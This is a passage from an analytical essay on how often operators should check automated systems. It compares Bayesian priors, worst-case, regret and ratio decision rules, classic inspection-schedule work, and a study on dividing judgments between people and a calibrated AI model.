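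These results seem hard to reconcile with the online-contract experiment by Roth and his colleagues, in which people checked far too seldom. Neither pattern should be expected everywhere, because the tasks differ in what a look seems to achieve. Someone who watches the lights learns something visible every time and knows that the goal is to find out which light is better. An operator who checks a reliable machine sees one correct output after another. Each check is a little evidence that the machine is good, but it feels as if it found nothing. The events in the light tasks were also common. No participant had to watch 1,000 rounds to learn which light to bet on, but the pharmacist's trial needs about that many checks to be informative.

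### Who chooses the prior?

The learner benchmark moves the dispute from the failure rate to the prior, and everyone who might choose the prior has an interest in the result. An operator accused of complacency could claim to have started with a prior equivalent to one fault in 100,000 hours, which would justify an interval of 14 hours on the first day. This is the same excuse that a benchmark based on perceived reliability allows. An investigator who chooses the prior after an accident knows that the system has failed, and will find it hard to imagine how reliable it looked before.

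The employer can avoid both problems by stating a prior before the work begins and justifying it, for example with the records of earlier models. The operator can then object in advance, and the investigator has a prior to apply. If the employer never stated one, it may be fairest to call operators "complacent" only if they check less often than any reasonable prior would allow. After 900 hours without a fault, the three priors in the earlier table permit intervals of 0.62 to 4.27 hours between checks. An operator who checks every two hours is within that range, but one who checks every ten hours is not.

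A single operator's record can hardly show that a prior was wrong. But a prior also predicts how faults will vary across many systems of the same general kind, so an employer with enough of them can test it. A gamma prior implies that the share of systems with no faults in their first t hours is (b/(b + t))^a. For 900 hours, this share is 64% under the prior with a = 0.1, 10% under the one with a = 1, and 0.2% under the one with a = 10, although all three predict an average of nine faults per system. An employer who has introduced 50 systems should therefore find about 32 with no faults in that time if the first prior is right, five if the second is, and probably none if the third is. This test works only if the new system resembles the old ones, so it can't help an operator of a wholly new kind of machine.

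### When other people bear the harm

Even a well-tested prior leaves a moral objection. The lucky operator who checks every 1.41 hours instead of every hour saves 0.29 units an hour in checks but allows an extra 0.41 units an hour in damage. If the operator's employer pays for the checks and patients suffer the damage, the operator's luck benefits the employer and harms the patients. Those patients didn't agree to the prior, and they receive less protection than patients whose operator happened to see a fault.

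Part of this objection is about the costs rather than the prior. The value of k should include harm to everyone. An employer that counts only the tenth of the damage it must pay for will choose an interval more than three times too long, whatever it believes about the failure rate.

Setting k higher protects patients better than starting from a more pessimistic prior. An employer who starts from one fault in 25 hours (a = 1, b = 25) instead of one in 100 halves the first interval, but after 900 hours without a fault, the interval is only 4% shorter than it would have been, because the record now outweighs the prior. Setting k four times as high halves the interval permanently. It also does not distort the estimate of the failure rate, which matters when somebody has to decide whether an alarm is real.

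The rest of the objection is about fairness between patients, which a higher k does not fix. An operator with a clean record will still check less often than a colleague with an identical system and a worse record. An employer could set a maximum interval between checks that applies whatever the operator's record. If the maximum is one hour and faults really come once in 50,000 hours, the unnecessary checks cost 0.81 units an hour, which many people would accept where lives are at stake. Choosing the maximum without relying on a prior requires a worst-case rule.

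### Judging a person and designing a system

To judge whether an operator behaved well, an investigator should use only the evidence the operator had at the time and a prior the operator had reason to accept. An operator who followed a schedule set by the employer is not complacent, even if the schedule was bad.

Designers of monitoring systems can look beyond one person's experience by pooling records or paying for a trial, and they can turn the result into a schedule so that no operator has to calculate a posterior mean during a shift. They should also decide how much to spend on learning the rate. The pharmacist in the earlier example does the tedious work of checking 1,000 bottles, but most of the benefit goes to patients and later users of the machine. A pharmacist whose employer asks only for fast and accurate work has little reason to volunteer, so skipping the trial is more the employer's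 mistake than the pharmacist's.

The true-rate benchmark is still useful to a designer once the rate is known, because it shows how much worse the operators did because they didn't know it. It does not show that any of them was careless. Suppose 100 operators each work 900 hours with systems that fail on average once in 500 hours. About 17 of them will see no faults and will check every 1.41 hours, and they have done nothing wrong. Their employer had the evidence to correct them but did not combine it. Updating the prior with a = 1 and b = 100 on all 100 records, which contain about 180 faults, gives an estimate of one fault in 498 hours and a best interval of almost exactly one hour for everybody.

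## What should the benchmark be if no prior can be defended?

For a wholly new kind of machine with no earlier records, the manufacturer, the employer and the operators can each propose a different prior, and none of them can show that the others are wrong. Suppose they agree only that silent faults occur between once in 500 hours and once in 50,000. Some decision rules need only this range, and some standards for checking don't use a failure rate.

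### Risk and ambiguity

Economists call a choice risky when people know the probabilities and ambiguous when they don't. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat the two differently. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow".

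No belief about the urn justifies both choices. The first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red, since yellow wins either way. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Ellsberg concluded that no set of probabilities could describe people who choose like this, although they chose deliberately and followed a simple rule.

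If an operator knows only that faults occur somewhere between once in 500 hours and once in 50,000 hours, the cost formula gives no single answer. The operator then faces ambiguity, rather than the risk they would face if they knew the rate was once in 5,000 hours.

### Planning for the worst rate

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) formalizes one way to choose under ambiguity. The decision-maker considers a set of priors, calculates each option's expected result under every prior, and judges the option by its lowest expected result. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red always has 30 winning balls, while a bet on black might have none. A bet on black or yellow always has 60, while a bet on red or yellow might have only 30. The rule therefore gives the choices most people make.

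Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who finds two gambles equally good never thinks a mixture of them worse, because a mixture can hedge against not knowing the odds. The theorem gives no guidance on which priors belong in the set.

For any checking interval, the cost is highest when the fault rate is highest, so under this rule the operator should plan for the highest rate, one fault in 500 hours, and check every hour. If the true rate is one in 50,000, checking every hour costs about five times the minimum. The lower end of the range doesn't affect the interval, so an operator who learned that the fault rate might be a thousand times lower than anyone had thought would still check every hour.

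### Minimizing regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a less pessimistic rule, which is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret at a given failure rate is its extra loss compared with the best policy for that rate, so losses that no policy could have avoided don't affect the choice.

For an operator who checks every T hours, the regret is 1/T + T − 2 units an hour if faults occur once in 500 hours, and 1/T + 0.01T − 0.2 if they occur once in 50,000. Rates in between never give more regret than the worse of these two. A longer interval raises the first figure and lowers the second for any T between 1 and 10 hours, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

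T − 2 = 0.01T − 0.2, which gives T = 1.8/0.99 ≈ 1.82 hours

A third rule minimizes the largest ratio, rather than the largest difference, between a policy's cost and the lowest possible cost. Under the sensitivity formula for persistent faults, the best interval is then the geometric mean of the two extremes, 1 hour and 10 hours, which is √(1 × 10), or 3.16 hours.

| Rule | Interval | Cost per hour at one fault in 500 hours | Cost per hour at one fault in 50,000 hours | Largest regret | Largest cost ratio |
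|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 hour | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 5.05 |
| Smallest regret | 1.82 hours | 2.37 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 2.84 |
| Smallest ratio | 3.16 hours | 3.48 | 0.35 | 1.48 | 1.74 |

An employer's costs are absolute amounts, so it has more reason to care about regret than about ratios. Paying five times too much for a very cheap system may be a smaller loss than paying 1.74 times too much for an expensive one. The ratio rule also fails if the lower limit on the failure rate is zero, because leaving a perfect system unchecked costs nothing and any checking is therefore infinitely many times too expensive. The regret rule still works and prescribes a check every two hours.

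The verdict on an operator depends on the choice of rule, much as it did on the choice of prior. Someone who checks every two and a half hours is complacent by the first two rules and sceptical by the third. Only intervals shorter than 1 hour or longer than 10 hours get the same verdict whatever the true failure rate is. For example, checking every 10 hours is better than checking every 20 at every failure rate being considered, so an investigator can call an operator who checks every 20 hours complacent without choosing a prior or a rule.

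### Checking two outputs in three

For one-off errors, the regret rule has a more surprising result. Let p, the probability that an output is wrong, lie somewhere between 0 and 0.3%, and let the operator check a share q of the outputs, chosen at random. With the usual costs, the expected cost per output is

q + (1 − q) × 1,000p

If the machine is perfect, the best policy is never to check, which costs nothing, so the regret is q. For other values of p below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, the regret is smaller. Above the threshold, the best policy is to check everything, which costs 1 unit, and the regret is

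q + (1 − q) × 1,000p − 1 = (1 − q)(1,000p − 1)

This is largest at the upper limit of 0.3%, where it equals 2(1 − q). Raising q increases the regret for a perfect machine and reduces it for a bad one, so the best share makes them equal:

q = 2(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3

The operator should check two-thirds of the outputs, which limits the largest expected regret to two-thirds of a unit per output, compared with 1 unit for checking everything and 2 for checking nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the operator would check everything, because that caps the expected cost at 1 unit.

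The mixture is useful only because nobody knows whether checking all the outputs or none is better. The economist Charles Manski has studied a similar problem in medicine, where a health authority may not know which of two treatments works better. Minimizing the largest regret can then mean giving some patients one treatment and some the other. Mixing the options, in both cases, also produces evidence about the one that might otherwise be dropped.

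Such evidence should change the range. Suppose the 0.3% limit comes from the rule of three after 1,000 correct outputs, and the operator recalculates it as more checks find nothing wrong. The share to check then falls steadily from two-thirds to about a quarter over the next 3,000 outputs. Reapplying the rule at each step doesn't guarantee the smallest regret over the machine's whole life, but it keeps the operator from abruptly stopping checks, as one following a posterior mean would.

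### Where the upper limit comes from

The two-thirds comes from the formula q = 1 − (threshold/upper limit), where q is the share of outputs to check. Once the costs are fixed, q depends only on the upper limit. After 1,000 correct outputs, a 5% cutoff in the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, so the share to check is 67%. A 1% cutoff raises the limit to 0.46% and the share to 78%, while a 20% cutoff lowers them to 0.16% and 38%. With no evidence, the only safe limit is 100%, and the rule is to check 999 outputs in 1,000.

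The upper limit has less influence on the interval for persistent faults, because of the square root, but the influence is still considerable. The next table keeps the lower limit at one fault in 50,000 hours and varies the upper one.

| Highest rate considered possible | Worst case | Smallest regret | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault in 50 hours | 0.32 hours | 0.61 hours | 1.78 hours |
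| One fault in 500 hours | 1 hour | 1.82 hours | 3.16 hours |
| One fault in 5,000 hours | 3.16 hours | 4.80 hours | 5.62 hours |

The ratio rule is equally sensitive to the lower limit. If an operator argues that faults might occur only once in 5 million hours, the interval grows from 3.16 hours to 10, even though the upper limit hasn't changed. This sensitivity makes the rule a poor benchmark for complacency, because an operator could justify less checking just by supposing that the machine might be more reliable. With the same change to the lower limit, the regret interval grows only from 1.82 to 1.98 hours.

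Records can supply an upper limit, as in the example of 1,000 correct outputs. So can an engineering argument or a contract that requires the manufacturer to withdraw any machine that exceeds the limit, but the operator's optimism about the machine cannot supply one.

### Inspection schedules without a known distribution

Engineers worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to complacency. In 1961 Cyrus Derman derived a schedule for checking a system whose failures only an inspection can reveal. According to *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963), Derman treated the distribution of failure times as entirely unknown and minimized the largest possible expected cost.

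A worst-case plan of this kind still needs an end date, since otherwise the cost of checks could grow without limit before the failure came. Suppose a system runs for a 40-hour week or until somebody finds a failure, whichever is sooner, and the failure may come at any moment. The worst moment is just after a check. A later failure also follows more checks, so the delay in finding it has to be shorter to keep the total cost the same. With the usual costs, each interval should be 3.6 seconds shorter than the one before. The operator starts with an interval of 17 minutes and makes about 283 checks if no failure appears, for a total cost of about 283 units at most. Hourly checks would cost an average of 80 units over the same week if faults occurred once in 500 hours.

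The first interval of 17 minutes is the same as the square-root formula gives for one fault in 40 hours. Planning for a single failure at the worst possible moment of the week is therefore close to assuming a rate of one a week, at least at the start. Because the plan uses the length of the operation in place of a failure rate, the first interval grows to two hours if the system is to run for 2,000 hours, even though nobody has learned anything about its reliability.

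Roeloffs assumed slightly more than Derman, namely that one percentile of the failure distribution was known, for instance that 10% of units fail within the first 1,000 hours. In his model, operation continued until somebody detected a failure or a stipulated time had passed. Even in the worst case, only a tenth of the failures then occur in those first 1,000 hours, which should allow fewer checks early on. An employer might be able to learn such a figure. If about 30 units all survive 1,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the share that fail by then is 10%.

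Later work varied these assumptions. Roeloffs (1967), in *Minimax surveillance schedules for replaceable units*, kept the single percentile but removed the end date and let the operator replace a unit at any time. Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, also assumed that the failure rate increases with age, which suits parts that wear out but perhaps not software. Chipoyera (2017), in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, notes that Beichelt extended Derman's work in 1981 to cases where the mean lifetime is known. For the silent faults in the running example, knowing the mean would be the same as knowing the rate.

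Randomizing the times of checks can reduce the worst-case average delay in detecting a fault. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses when the event happens and the inspector chooses a fixed number of inspection times at random. For example, if an operator checks every hour from a random starting minute, a fault at any given moment goes undetected for half an hour on average. If the checks always come on the hour, faults that tend to begin at one minute past usually go undetected for 59 minutes.

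### A deadline for finding faults

A standard can also avoid relying on a failure rate by setting a maximum time to detection. Suppose a tank overflows 40 minutes after its level controller sticks, and an operator needs ten minutes to stop the flow. Someone then has to check the tank at least every 30 minutes. This interval comes from the size of the tank and the speed of the pump, which an engineer can measure, and it stays the same whether controllers stick every month or every century.

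A log can show that an operator broke such a rule, but not that the operator checked less often than was worthwhile, because the rule doesn't establish whether preventing an overflow is worth the effort. If the controller sticks once in 10 million hours, an operator who checks twice an hour makes 20 million checks for each overflow prevented. An employer might consider that worthwhile for a tank of chlorine but not for a tank of rainwater, and would need a rough idea of the failure rate to decide.

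For one-off errors, a deadline means checking each output before release. This is the same as the full-verification standard, so it has the same weakness.

### Comparing groups

Most experiments on complacency compare groups, which doesn't require a failure rate either. If experimenters randomly assign people to two conditions with the same system, costs and evidence, and one group checks half as often as the other, at least one group must be departing from the optimum, though the comparison doesn't show which. If the groups differ in training, the comparison may not show even that, because training can make checks quicker and so justify more of them.

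Comparisons are more informative when theory predicts the size of the difference. Under the square-root rule for persistent faults, the costs cancel when we compare two systems. If operators know that one model of pump develops silent faults four times as often as another, they should check it twice as often, however rare the faults are. An employer can test whether they do without knowing either rate.

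Operators who check both pumps equally often are not using what they know about them. But an operator who checks both pumps only a tenth as often as needed would pass the test, as long as the ratio of checks between them was right.

### Choosing a policy by its results

A designer may not need to judge the operator's checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how well people and an AI system performed together and used the results to choose a division of labor.

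Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities so that statements rated 70% were true about 70% of the time. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's probability. From these judgments, the researchers estimated V(x), the share of correct answers when people see a probability of x. They call this a "sufficient statistic" because, if accuracy depends only on the probability shown, a designer can compare policies without knowing anything else about how people think.

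At x = 50%, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and give people the rest. The researchers predicted that this policy would be right 75.1% of the time, and in a second stage with new participants they estimated 74.9%. Leaving every decision to people who could see the AI's probability gave 72.3%, and leaving every decision to the AI would have given 73.3%. The researchers' worst prediction, for people with no help from the AI, was off by 1.6 percentage points.

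The results show that a record of checking can mislead. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. On the statements where the AI was confident, people lost accuracy by following it too little, yet an investigator who had only a log of their effort might suspect complacency. Agarwal and colleagues traced most of this loss to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

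In the cost model, an operator who always does better with more information can waste effort by checking but can't make the result worse. In this experiment, human review made the result worse in many cases. Even when the AI had a 30% chance of being wrong, the designer would have done slightly better to skip review, even if it had been free.

An employer can use the method to decide which cases to send to people, given how those people actually behave. It can't show whether a particular person was careless, because V combines effort, skill and judgment in one number. The method also still depends on a failure rate, because a calibrated probability is a failure rate for each case. The researchers could calculate it because they had an answer for every statement. By the rule of three, confirming a stated probability of 99.9% would take about 3,000 outputs given that probability, without an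 error.

The answer key has to be reliable too. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the database, and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. As automation improves, more of its apparent failures may be mistakes in the answer key.

They also used the same estimate of V to predict the best policy for the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access, without running another experiment. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Under the predicted policy, people should judge 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and they would add 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, down from 2.3. This prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

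### Does every rule contain a prior?

A Bayesian can reply that these rules still assume a prior without stating it, because every interval between checks is the best one for some average failure rate. The worst-case rule's hourly checks are best if the average is one fault in 500 hours, the regret rule's 1.82-hour interval if it is one in about 1,650, and the ratio rule's 3.16-hour interval if it is one in 5,000. If only the two extreme rates were possible, operators following these rules would be acting as if the chance of having the worse system were 100%, 30% and 9%, respectively. A Bayesian would ask them to state and defend those beliefs.

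The regret rule for one-off errors is harder to defend on these terms. Checking two outputs in three is optimal for a Bayesian only if the average error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the rate at which checking and not checking cost the same. If the cost of a missed error doubles to 2,000 units, the rule raises the share checked to five-sixths. The average rate that would justify this falls to exactly 1 in 2,000, as if the operator had become more confident in the machine because its errors became more expensive.

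Ellsberg's urn gives a partial answer. A person who follows the worst-case rule acts as if the urn had no black balls when choosing between red and black, and as if it had no yellow ones when choosing between the two combined bets. A Bayesian can find a prior that fits either choice, but no single prior fits both. Ellsberg and the Bayesians disagree about whether this makes the person irrational or shows that a prior is the wrong description of someone who doesn't know the odds. Someone who follows the regret rule can likewise say that they never believed the rate of 1 in 2,000, and that it is a by-product of limiting the possible loss.

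The Bayesian objection is stronger against the range itself. Saying that faults occur at most once in 500 hours gives higher rates a probability of zero, which few priors would do. Even at that upper limit, the probability of two faults in the first ten hours is about 1 in 5,000. If two did occur, a Bayesian who had left some room for higher rates would raise the estimate and check more often. An operator following the worst-case rule would still check every hour until somebody changed the limit. An employer who uses a range should therefore say in advance what evidence would change it.
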